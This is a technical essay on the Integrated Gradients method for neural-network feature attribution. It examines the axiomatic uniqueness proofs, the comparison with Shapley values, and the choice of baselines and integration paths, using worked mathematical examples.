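Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it. But people do use other paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a method that chooses its path according to the network's gradients, and proves that symmetric features get equal scores if their values stay equal along the whole path. So symmetry alone is a weak reason to prefer IG to a rival method.

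### Repairing the theorems

To recover Friedman's result for neural networks, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. The axiom rules out negative scores for any feature if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline towards their actual values. This excludes the score of $-1$ above, since $x_1x_2$ stays at 0 from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$.

The only methods that satisfy the new axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages over monotone paths. An average may put all its weight on one path, as IG does, or spread it over many. The theorem covers analytic functions, which a power series describes near every point, and extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along the kinks.

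Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then single out the straight line with affine scale invariance. This axiom requires the scores to stay the same when someone changes a feature's unit or zero point, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the model to match. Their own counterexample violates this axiom. Its path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ is straight, and each feature gets a score of $1/2$ for the function $x_1x_2$. If $x_2$ is measured in a unit twice as large, its value becomes $1/2$, the function becomes $2x_1x_2$ and the output is still 1. But the path now bends, and the scores change to $4/5$ and $1/5$.

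Scale invariance forces a path to keep its shape however the features are scaled. If every feature differs from its baseline value, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. The symmetry proof then applies, so the path must be the diagonal. Undoing the change of units turns the diagonal into the straight line between the original points. Without scale invariance, even a stronger version of symmetry that also covers features whose values swap places isn't enough to prove that the path is straight.

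The results above assume that the method uses a single path, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove results that start from attribution methods of any kind. One of these uses proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. Sundararajan and Najmi had already claimed uniqueness using proportionality, but Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn criticised their proof because it, too, relied on a cost-sharing result that doesn't carry over directly to neural networks.

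The corrected proof takes a theorem from cost sharing that covers functions that never decrease, and uses linearity to extend it to other functions. For example, $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ decreases as $x_2$ rises on the unit square, but adding $2x_2$ gives a function that never decreases as either variable rises. The theorem determines the scores for this sum and for $2x_2$, and subtracting the scores for $2x_2$ from those for the sum gives the scores for $x_1^2 - x_2^2$.

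Another theorem uses symmetric monotonicity, which compares features' scores divided by their changes in value. If the slope of $F$ with respect to one feature is nowhere greater than the slope of $G$ with respect to another, the first feature's ratio for $F$ must not exceed the second feature's ratio for $G$. A feature that doesn't change must score 0.

This axiom can determine a score without reference to a path. In the earlier example, $x_1x_2^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2^2$. The function $x_2^3/3$ has the same slope with respect to $x_2$. Since that function depends only on $x_2$, dummy and completeness give $x_2$ the function's whole value, which is $8/3$, or $4/3$ per unit of change. Equal slopes require equal scores per unit, so $x_1$ must also get $4/3$ per unit in the original function. Since $x_1$ changes by 1, its score is $4/3$, and completeness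 leaves $8/3$ for $x_2$. These are the IG scores. Repeating this argument determines the scores for every product of powers, and polynomials can approximate the slopes of any smooth function as closely as needed.

The last theorem assumes that each feature's share of the score for a product of powers is proportional to its exponent, so $x_2$ gets twice the share of $x_1$ in $x_1x_2^2$. It also assumes that the scores of a function's Taylor approximations converge to the scores of the function.

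| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only IG | Functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone single-path methods | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Smooth functions and ReLU networks |
| All attribution methods | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Smooth functions and ReLU networks |
| All attribution methods | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity, and non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks | Smooth functions and ReLU networks |
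| All attribution methods | Linearity, shares proportional to powers, convergence of Taylor approximations | Smooth functions |

Here "smooth" again means analytic, and the results for ReLU networks apply only where IG exists. The third row does not need non-decreasing positivity if symmetric monotonicity compares small finite changes instead of slopes.

### The difference from the Shapley value

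The best-known average over several paths is the Shapley value, which also comes from the theory of sharing costs. Start with all features at their baseline values and switch them to their actual values one at a time, crediting each feature with the change in output when it switches. Do this for every possible order and average the results. With $n$ features there are $n!$ orders, and each is a path along the edges of the box between baseline and input. (Researchers also use Shapley values to divide credit among training examples.)

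Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley value on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so IG attributes the whole change to it and the scores are $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value switches the features from baseline to input one at a time. The minimum stays at 0 until both have switched, so the second feature to switch gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives $(1/2, 1/2)$.

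They say that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective, which seems right because the results measure different things. A small increase in $x_1$ would raise the output, but a small increase in $x_2$ would not. Setting either feature back to 0 would bring the output to 0, so the IG score of 0 for $x_2$ does not mean that $x_2$ could be removed without effect.

A product of unequal powers separates the methods more sharply. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, with a baseline of zero and both features at 2, the output is $2^{101}$. IG attributes $100/101$ of this to $x_1$ and $1/101$ to $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, because the calculation multiplies by $x_1$ a hundred times and by $x_2$ once. This is a good argument when measuring how strongly the output responds to each feature, since a 1% rise in $x_1$ nearly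 triples the output and a 1% rise in $x_2$ adds 1%. But the equal split is hard to fault as a measure of what happens when a feature is absent, because setting either feature to zero makes the output zero.

The Shapley value is complete and linear, gives nothing to features the model ignores, preserves symmetry and does not depend on units. It fails proportionality and symmetric monotonicity. For example, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ is 27 at $(1, 2)$, with a baseline of zero. The slopes for the two features equal each other at every point, so both axioms require scores of 9 and 18, which IG gives. The Shapley value instead averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can change from baseline to input. $x_1$ adds 1 if it changes first and 19 if it changes second, so the Shapley values are 10 for $x_1$ and 17 for $x_2$.

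The Shapley value is impractical to compute exactly. For an image with 10,000 features, a single order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, and there are $10{,}000!$ orders. The Shapley value also uses inputs that combine some pixels from the photograph with others from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these mixtures lead to misleading scores because they may be unlike anything in the training data. The same concern applies to the points on the straight line, although a darkened photograph is probably less unusual than a mixture.

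Sundararajan and Najmi found that researchers also apply the Shapley value in several ways, which differ in how they use the model and the training data and give very different results. The same classical uniqueness theorem can be cited for each version, so it can't be used to choose between them. They recommend replacing missing features with their baseline values, as in the examples here, and give a separate uniqueness theorem for this version.

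### When the line runs along a kink

IG is undefined for some inputs to ordinary networks. An example is $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The partial derivatives are 1 and 0 where $x_1$ is larger, and 0 and 1 where $x_2$ is larger, but neither exists where $x_1 = x_2$. Every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input satisfies $x_1 = x_2$.

Sundararajan and colleagues state that completeness holds for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas show that this condition is too weak. It allows $\max$, which isn't differentiable on the diagonal, because the diagonal has no area in the plane. They also mention Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so that integrating the slope gives 0. Their corrected theorem requires a limit on how steep the function can be,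 which rules out the staircase, and differentiability at almost every point of the path, which rules out $\max$ on the diagonal.

Software usually returns a number for $\max$ anyway, by using a convention such as a slope of 0 for a ReLU at exactly 0. The result then depends on how the developer wrote the function. The scores are $(0, 1)$ if $\max$ is written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, and $(1, 0)$ if it is written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$. Both sets of scores pass the completeness check.

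This can happen with photographs. Two equally bright pixels stay equally bright all the way from a black baseline, so if a network takes the maximum over them, the whole path lies on the kink. One remedy is to replace the ReLU in either formula with softplus, a rounded version of it, which gives scores of $(1/2, 1/2)$ however slight the rounding. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the scores from such smoothed networks converge to the IG scores of the original network whenever the line stays off the kinks almost everywhere. This result does not cover the diagonal of $\max$, where the original IG scores are undefined.

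### An argument from changes of coordinates

A change of units rescales each feature separately. The activations inside a network allow a more drastic change, because we can treat the list of numbers a layer outputs as a vector and describe it with any set of axes.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, presented a method for finding better axes than individual neurons in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They wanted a measure of how strongly features in one layer affect features in the next, and Apollo's LessWrong post *Interpretability* gives their reasons for choosing IG. The post adds a requirement about axes to the four axioms of the 2017 paper. If one axis points from the baseline straight towards the activation, that axis must receive all the credit, since the activation has no component along the others.

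Suppose a layer's activation is $(1, 1)$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$, and we switch to new axes, with $u$ along the diagonal and $v$ at right angles to it. The activation becomes $u = \sqrt{2}$, $v = 0$. Along the straight line from the baseline, $v$ stays at 0, so it scores 0 whatever the next layer computes. A path that raises one of the original activations and then the other moves $v$ away from 0 and back. For the function $uv$, this path gives $u$ and $v$ scores of $1/2$ and $-1/2$, or the reverse, depending on which activation rises first.

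According to the post's proof sketch, any average over monotone paths will credit an irrelevant direction for some function unless all its weight is on the straight line. The reasoning is plausible, but the requirement comes close to assuming its conclusion, because forbidding credit to any sideways direction is almost the same as requiring the path to be straight.

It also does not make the scores independent of the axes. In the original coordinates, $uv$ is half the difference of two squares, and IG gives the activations $1/2$ and $-1/2$. In the new coordinates, IG gives both axes 0. The argument is also much weaker for inputs such as age and income, whose axes have a meaning, so nobody would want to rotate them.

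In the comments, one reader saw no need for completeness, doubted that any sensible method could have it, and did not think the slope at the baseline should matter. Someone replied tentatively that completeness keeps scores on a proper scale, and pointed out that the post's title calls IG only "a decent attribution method".

Replacing an activation with its baseline value and measuring the effect is faster than IG for one pair of features. But IG can be faster for scoring every connection between two layers, because one gradient contains the slopes for all the features in the earlier layer.

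### Which axioms a user has reason to accept

The doubt about completeness is reasonable when causes act together. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the effect of removing each feature is 1, so the two effects add up to twice the actual change, as the effects of the two multiplied routes did. Completeness requires the method to divide a joint effect that belongs to neither feature alone, and IG's rule here gives each feature half. The rule is useful if the scores have to account for a number, such as an insurance premium that a model calculates from a customer's credit history. It matters much less for ranking features.

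Linearity is easiest to defend for a model that averages the outputs of several networks, because averaging the networks' attributions then gives the model's attributions. Linearity also means that doubling a model's output doubles its attributions. The axiom helps only when the number being explained is a linear combination of the networks' corresponding outputs. If the model averages logits and the user wants to explain a probability, the axiom doesn't apply, because the model's probability is not a linear combination of the networks' probabilities.

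A method that gives up linearity can choose a different path for each network, possibly one that avoids unrealistic inputs. But its scores for a weighted sum of models may not equal the weighted sum of their scores, and most of the uniqueness proofs no longer apply. Methods that keep linearity and are also complete face an impossibility theorem that limits what they can reveal about a model's behaviour.

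Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural in cost sharing than in machine learning, since pounds from different investors are interchangeable in a way that a patient's age and blood pressure are not. But the axiom applies only when the model adds its inputs together, which makes them interchangeable. Combined with affine scale invariance, it also covers weighted sums. In a model that applies a sigmoid to $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, each feature's score must be proportional to its term in the sum, which is how people already read such models. Without proportionality, a method could give 10 and 17 in the cubic example above, and a user who thinks in terms of switching features on and off might prefer those scores.

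Implementation invariance suits a user who cares only about what a model does. Training can produce different parameters that compute the same function, and a bank explaining a refused loan would not want the explanation to depend on which set training produced. Without the axiom, an engineer could change every explanation by rewriting a formula, as with $f$ and $g$.

However, the guarantee covers only networks whose outputs are equal for all possible inputs. Two networks that agree on every real photograph can still have different slopes on the darkened images between a photograph and the black baseline, so their attributions can differ. The axiom is also the wrong requirement for explaining how a network reaches its output, because $f$ and $g$ compute the same function by different steps, and an explanation of those steps should differ between them.

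## The baseline: what counts as an absent feature

An IG score is relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what the score measures. For $F = x_1x_2^2$ at the input $(1, 2)$ again, the baseline $(0, 0)$ gave scores of $4/3$ and $8/3$. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, $x_1$ doesn't change between baseline and input, so it scores 0 and $x_2$ gets the whole increase of 4. With the baseline $(0, 2)$, $x_2$ is the feature that doesn't change, and the scores are $(4, 0)$.

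None of these answers is wrong. Someone who uses $(1, 0)$ takes $x_1 = 1$ for granted and asks what $x_2$ added. The output is 0 at all three baselines, so every pair of scores adds up to 4. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's output at the baseline is near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself and the user can ignore the baseline. All three baselines pass this check, so it doesn't help choose between them.

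In a photograph, a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, because it doesn't change between the baseline and the image. If a network recognises killer whales by their black skin, the skin still gets no credit. A white baseline would give the skin a score, but the whale's white patches would then score zero.

The same thing happens with tabular data. Suppose a medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets a score of 0, even if it is the only reason the model predicts danger.

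### Single images that stand for absence

Using a black image as the baseline means treating darkness as the absence of information. People often call this the zero baseline, but if a developer has standardised the features (subtracted each feature's average and divided by its spread), a vector of zeros is the average input, not a black image.

When the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, the missing information is fine detail. Blurring keeps the broad areas of colour, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes and gets little attribution, while edges get a lot.

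A random-noise baseline represents an absent pixel as one whose value is unknown. This avoids favouring one colour, but some of the noisy pixels will match the photograph by chance, which leaves blind spots scattered across the image.

Another candidate is the most distant image, which sets every pixel to whichever extreme is further from its original value. Every pixel then changes, so none scores zero merely for matching the baseline. However, dark areas become white and light areas black, so a person could probably still recognise the whale, which makes the image a poor representation of missing information.

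The training mean gives each feature its average value. Each value is typical on its own, but together they may not form a typical input. Averaging thousands of photographs produces a blurred image, and a mean over houses may include 0.7 garages.

### Averaging over many baselines

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed a method called Expected Gradients, which averages IG scores over a whole distribution $D$ of baselines, normally the training data:

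$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

We can estimate this by picking a random training example $x'$ and a random position $\alpha$ on the line from $x'$ to the input, then computing the gradient there. We multiply each feature's slope by its change from $x'$ to the input, and average over many such draws. With more draws, this average converges to the result of computing a full integral for every baseline. The scores add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over $D$. A black pixel can now get a nonzero score, because every training image in which that pixel isn't black can contribute to it.

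Erion and colleagues wanted attributions that were fast enough to compute during training, where they penalised a network if, for example, neighbouring pixels had very different scores. Ordinary IG would need tens or hundreds of extra gradients at every training step, but Expected Gradients could use a single draw at a time because the errors average out over many steps.

Erion and colleagues also compared Expected Gradients with ordinary IG on 18 benchmarks that use synthetic data. They report higher scores for Expected Gradients on 17 of them, which they call significant ($p = 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$). The p-value assumes the benchmarks are independent, although they are variations on one test, and most of the gaps are only about 2%. The benchmarks also hide features by replacing them with average, resampled or imputed values. This is close to how Expected Gradients represents absence, so the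 comparison may favour it.

In 2020, researchers compared most of these baselines on Inception V4, a network that classifies photographs. For each baseline, they scored the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with average or blurred values, and recorded how far the logit for the correct label fell. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did quite well. They then removed a patch at the centre of mass of the scores instead. All the baselines did about equally well on this test and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

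The comparison ended without a winner, and it could hardly have produced one. Every baseline got 500 gradient samples, although an average over many baselines needs more samples to settle down than a single baseline does. And anyone who deletes a pixel has to put something in its place, which is the baseline problem over again. (Deletion tests have other difficulties as well.)

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) summarises several other experiments that varied the baseline, on brain scans, climate data, credit-card records and photographs. The attributions changed with the baseline in every experiment. In a benchmark with known correct answers, Arras and colleagues got better results with a baseline of average colours than with one of zeros.

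### Three meanings of "neutral"

Many researchers say the baseline should be neutral, but they disagree on what that means. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and a network gives one patient a probability of 0.3. Sundararajan and colleagues look for a baseline with an output near 0, which leaves a rise of about 0.3 to explain. Morasso and colleagues consider an input neutral when the network can't classify it either way, with a probability of 0.5, so there is a fall of 0.2 to explain. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) takes the average prediction as neutral, in this case 0.1, which leaves a rise of 0.2. The definition therefore determines whether the attributions explain why the patient's risk is high or why it is low.

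Under the 2025 guidelines, the baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely, fall within the region that the data occupy, and be the boundary point closest to the input. The search for candidates starts from a data point and repeatedly moves it towards a random example of whichever class the network currently gives the lower probability. The steps get smaller as the probability approaches 0.5.

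Using the closest boundary point as the baseline helps because the straight line from it to the input can't cross the boundary again. Any second crossing would be closer to the input. The line also leaves the boundary at a right angle, in the direction of the gradient. Each feature therefore changes in the direction that favours the predicted class, at least near the baseline, so the scores tend to be positive.

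Morasso and colleagues count positive scores as a success. In their experiments, which used only synthetic data, the recommended baseline gave positive scores and more distant baselines gave both positive and negative ones. But this pattern follows largely from the geometry and is not evidence that the scores are right.

A linear model shows what can go wrong when the baseline is the closest point on the decision boundary. Suppose the logit is $x_1 + x_2$, so the boundary is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, and the input is $(3, -1)$. The closest boundary point is $(2, -2)$, which gives both features a score of 1. The point $(0, 0)$ is also on the boundary and gives scores of $3$ and $-1$. Only the scores from the second baseline show that $x_2$ was negative and counted against the decision.

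For any linear model, the scores from the closest boundary point are proportional to the squares of the model's weights, so every input gets the same proportions regardless of its features. The scores also depend on units. If we measure $x_2$ in a unit half as large, the closest point moves and the scores become 1.6 and 0.4, so the procedure as a whole loses the affine scale invariance that singled out the straight line. The guidelines make most sense for a user who wants to know the smallest change that would have changed the decision.

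### A population of neutral inputs

Hentschel argues that choosing a baseline means choosing a distribution of baselines. A fixed baseline puts all the weight on one point, and Expected Gradients spreads it evenly over the data. His method, Canonical Integrated Gradients, uses real inputs for which the model gives the neutral prediction. There are usually many such inputs, just as $x_1x_2^2$ is 0 at all three of the baselines above. Since few training examples will have exactly the neutral prediction, the method gives more weight to those that come close, then adjusts the weights so that the weighted average prediction is exactly neutral.

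One of his examples makes the differences easy to calculate. The model is $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, and the features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction for the average input, $(0, 0)$, is 1. Suppose we want to explain the prediction for that input.

| Baselines | Change to explain | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
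| All inputs (Expected Gradients) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Inputs with a neutral prediction | −1 | −0.56 | −0.44 |

With the mean input as the baseline, there is no difference in prediction to attribute. Expected Gradients attributes the low prediction to $x_1$, because $(x_1 - 1)^2$ is 1 here and 2 on average. If the baselines are limited to inputs with a prediction of 2, however, $x_2$ averages 0.44, so its value of 0 is below average and it receives part of the attribution.

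Hentschel calls the difference between Expected Gradients and his own method a bias, because more data will not remove it. It's a bias only for someone who wants to compare the input with neutral cases. The features are unrelated in the data and become related only when we select cases by their prediction. Since $x_2 = 0$ is also exactly average, a user might reasonably not want to blame it for a below-average prediction.

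He accepts that other questions need other baselines. He would use accepted applications as the baseline to explain why a bank rejected an application rather than accepting it, and other girls to explain how a newborn girl's predicted adult height differs from what is usual for girls. These examples are more persuasive than the idea that one baseline is canonical, because each starts from a specific question.

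How much the choice of baseline matters depends on what the scores are for. Hentschel trained a network on small images of handwritten digits and compared attributions for 540 test images. Averaged over all the images, the importance of each pixel was almost the same for the mean image, Expected Gradients and his own method, with correlations of about 0.99, while the correlation for the black image was about 0.75. But for individual images, Expected Gradients and his method agreed on the most important pixel only 55% of the time.

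The results for house prices were similar. Average feature importance had a correlation of about 0.995 between methods, yet the top feature for a particular house differed in 17–20% of cases. The choice among realistic baselines may therefore matter little to a developer who wants to know which features a model relies on overall, but it matters to a homeowner who asks about one valuation.

His method was also about twelve times as fast as Expected Gradients on the housing data, but it used 123 baselines while Expected Gradients used 1,000. On the digits, where he measured precision, Expected Gradients needed only about 8% more baselines to be as precise as his method. Most of the speedup probably comes from using fewer baselines, which users of either method can do.

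### References close to the input

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues want baselines that the network treats much like the input. They start with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, IG gives the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ scores of 2.5 and 3.5, and the input $(4, 4)$ scores of 10 and 6. They call these scores misleading because both inputs are in the region where $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$.

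Their remedy is to group the training examples by the network's logits and draw baselines from the input's own group. They tested it on 50,000 photographs with two image classifiers, using tests that insert or delete the highest-scoring pixels. For the classifier VGG-16, their method had an insertion score of 0.487, against 0.443 for Expected Gradients and 0.425 for IG. In the deletion test, where lower is better, it scored only very slightly better than Expected Gradients (0.175 against 0.180).

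IG used only 20 steps in these comparisons. Swain and Singhi found large numerical errors with so few steps on another image classifier, so some of IG's disadvantage may come from numerical error rather than its baseline.

The reasoning also has a problem, because IG's scores for $(4, 4)$ correctly account for the function's rise from 0 to 16, part of which happened where $x_2$ had the larger weight. If the baseline and the input lie in the same linear region, the slope is constant and IG reduces to a single gradient multiplied by the change in each feature. This brings back the saturation problem that IG was meant to solve. In the one-ReLU example, where the input was 2, moving the baseline from 0 to 1.5 lowers the score of $x$ from 1 to 0. In practice, the groups are much larger than a single linear region, so the method may avoid the most severe cases.

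Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, point out that there is no agreed definition of an absent feature in an image. They propose defining it with a baseline in which every pixel differs from the input by at least a set amount, but the network's output stays almost the same. By completeness, the scores must then add up to almost zero. Such scores might show which pixels pull the output in opposite directions, but they can't explain where the output came from.

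### Baselines for text

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding, in which every number representing a token is 0. This embedding generally corresponds to no token, so the network may never have processed it in training. The network's output for it could therefore be close to arbitrary, and every IG score depends on that output.

Zero isn't a special point in embedding space either. A developer could add a fixed vector to every token's embedding and subtract it again in the first layer. The output for every real sentence would stay the same, but the zero vector would now represent a different point, so the scores could change.

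The embedding of a "mask" token is easier to defend as a baseline if training used that token to replace hidden words, because then the model has learned something about missing words. Averaging the scores over baselines made of real tokens is the text version of Expected Gradients.

### Absence as an intervention

Suppose a model uses a patient's age and weight, and we want to know what it does for an 80-year-old when weight is absent. We could fill in weights from all patients, or only from patients who are about 80. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for using all patients. Their paper is about Shapley values, but the same choice arises for any method that replaces features.

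The argument depends on separating the patient's real weight from the number that somebody enters into the program. Age and weight are related in the world. The program's output, however, depends only on the numbers it receives, and anyone can change one number and leave the others alone. To learn what a number does, we should therefore set it ourselves, which is an intervention in the sense of Judea Pearl's theory of causality. If $T$ is the set of features that we keep and $R$ is the rest, then

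$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_R)],$$

where $X_R$ follows its ordinary distribution, not its distribution among cases that resemble this one. Nobody needs to know whether age affects weight in real people, because the only causal claim is that the inputs determine the program's output.

This gives a causal basis for Sundararajan and Najmi's objection to crediting features the model ignores. The earlier model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$. If the values 0 and 1 are equally likely, the output at $(1, 1)$ is 1/2 above average. If we fill in $x_1$ from cases with the same $x_2$, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/4. If we fill it in from all cases, $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0. IG also gives $x_2$ a score of 0 for any baseline, so in this respect it agrees with the second, interventional method.

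Janzing and colleagues also tested the two approaches on linear models of simulated data and of smartphone sensor data, and found smaller errors for the interventional one. But they defined the correct score as the feature's weight times its distance from its average. For a linear model, that is exactly the interventional Shapley value and the Expected Gradients score, so the test measures how much the two definitions differ but can't show which is better.

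Measuring from the average can give different scores to two features that have equal values and that the model treats alike. For $x_1 + x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, with feature averages of 1.2 and 1.7, the scores are 0.8 and 0.3. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its average does more to explain an unusual output, which is convincing if the user wants to explain an unusual output.

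The argument against interventions is that they create inputs that don't exist. In the example with two equal features, these inputs include $(0, 1)$, which never occurs. Training does little to constrain a neural network's output on such an input. Hentschel lists Aas, Jullum and Løland, and Frye and colleagues, among those who argue for staying close to real data and respecting the relationships between features. Doing so requires estimating how every feature depends on every combination of the others, which is hard when there are many features.

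The interventional reading is better for checking which features a model uses. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses postcode shouldn't see postcode given credit only because it predicts income. The objection about unrealistic inputs still applies, though, and is a good reason to draw baselines from real data where possible.

Realistic baselines only partly answer the objection that a baseline may not correspond to a real input, because IG also needs gradients at points between the baseline and the input. The midpoint between two real photographs, for example, looks like a double exposure. Hentschel raises this objection to unrealistic baselines, but it also applies to his own method. Avoiding such blends requires a path that isn't straight.

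## The choice of integration path

After fixing the baseline and the input, we still have to choose the path between them. Take $F = x_1x_2^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$ again. If $x_1$ changes first, its slope $x_2^2$ is 0 because $x_2$ is still 0, so $x_2$ receives the full increase of 4 and the attributions are $(0, 4)$. If $x_2$ changes first, its slope $2x_1x_2$ is 0 because $x_1$ is still 0, and the attributions are $(4, 0)$. The straight line gives $(4/3, 8/3)$.

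Each pair adds up to 4, so completeness can't choose between them.

### Why researchers leave the straight line

Points on the path between the baseline and the input may be unlike any real input. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives an example from genetics, where each position in a genotype can take only a few discrete values. Rounding every position to a permitted value may still produce a combination that nobody in the data carries. The paper instead builds its path from genotypes observed in the cohort.

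The other reason is that IG maps of photographs are often noisy, with speckles of high scores on the background. Suppose two background pixels brighten at the same rate, and on some stretch of the line the output rises by 5 per unit of the first and falls by 5 per unit of the second. The output stays flat on that stretch, but the first pixel's score rises and the second's falls by the same amount.

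*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al.) reports this pattern in a photograph of a bird. The output barely changed after $\alpha = 0.3$, but the gradient stayed large. The gradients at different steps also pointed in similar directions, so the unwanted credit built up instead of cancelling.

"Noise" is a slightly loaded word for these attributions, because the network really is sensitive to those pixels at those points on the path, and the scores measure that sensitivity correctly. Critics object that a user who asks about a photograph doesn't care how the network responds to darkened copies of it.

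Some methods can remove some of this noise without moving the path. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes a family of methods that divide the change in output at each step among the features by a chosen rule. One existing rule divides it in proportion to the squares of the slopes. The two background pixels then get no credit, because there is no change to divide. But for $2x_1 - x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the same rule gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2, so $x_2$ gets positive credit even though it lowers the output.

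### Paths through realistic images

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) describes a way to keep the path close to real photographs. The method first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them. It then finds a shortest path between the two end points on the curved surface of images that the autoencoder can produce, and integrates the classifier's gradient along that path.

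Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Manifold IG and several other methods in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They paired each of three image datasets with each of three networks, giving nine settings. Their main measure is the network's average confidence as pixels are added, highest-scoring first, minus its average confidence as pixels are deleted in the same order. Manifold IG scored within 0.025 of ordinary IG in every setting and below it in seven.

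This is little evidence that realism alone improves the scores. The comparison wasn't very fair, though, because it used a purely black baseline, which the autoencoder in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* can't reproduce.

### Paths set by the photograph

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan proposed Blur IG in 2020. The baseline is a heavily blurred copy of the input image, and the path gradually reduces the blur until the original returns. Like IG, the method sums gradients along the path to get the scores and needs one gradient per step. It requires no optimisation. It works only on inputs that can be blurred, so it can't be used on tabular data such as ages and incomes.

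Blur IG scored 0.347 on Kim and colleagues' measure and IG scored 0.192, using the classifier InceptionV3 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Part of the difference could come from the baseline, since IG started from a black image.

Kim and colleagues' own method, Spectral IG, keeps the black baseline and changes only the path. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the baseline from the photograph, which gives a grid of numbers for each colour.
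2. Use singular value decomposition to write each grid as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from the largest to the smallest. The large ones usually contain the broad shapes, and the small ones contain texture and noise.
3. Start from the baseline and fade the patterns in, with the largest first and some overlap between them.
4. Sum the gradients along this path, as in any path method.

At any stage, the patterns added so far give the closest possible copy of the photograph for that number of patterns, at least when the patterns don't overlap. Kim and colleagues accept that this is a reason to choose the path but doesn't show that the attributions are faithful. With 200 steps, the method took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for Integrated Gradients (IG). The method beat IG in all nine settings, scoring 0.378 on ImageNet with InceptionV3. In a small study on text, it came close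 to IG's performance only when the overlap was large, which makes the path nearly straight.

Spectral IG can also violate the symmetry axiom. One example is a four-pixel image that is white except for a black pixel at the bottom right, with a model that multiplies the two top pixels. The top pixels are interchangeable in the model and equally bright, so the axiom requires equal scores. With the overlap that Kim and colleagues use, the left pixel gets 0.28 and the right one gets 0.72. The bottom-right pixel is black at both ends of the path but rises to about 0.41 of full brightness in between, so it could get a nonzero score in a model that used it.

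Kim and colleagues prove that if flipping or rotating the image never changes the network's output, the scores flip or rotate with the image. This is weaker than the original symmetry axiom, which applies to any pair of interchangeable features.

### Guided IG

Guided IG lets the network's own gradients choose the route. Ideally, the path would minimise

$$\sum_{i} \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\right| dt,$$

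which is the total credit given out along the path, ignoring signs. Finding the true minimum would mean knowing the network's output everywhere, so the algorithm makes a greedy choice at each step:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the features that haven't reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest slopes, ignoring signs.
3. Move those features towards their final values and leave the others where they are.
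4. Add each moved feature's slope times its change to its score.
5. Compute the gradient at the new point and repeat until every feature has arrived.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) mistakenly describes the rule as following the steepest slopes, when it does the opposite. The algorithm computes about one gradient per step, but each point depends on the gradient at the previous one, so a computer can't process the steps for one image in parallel.

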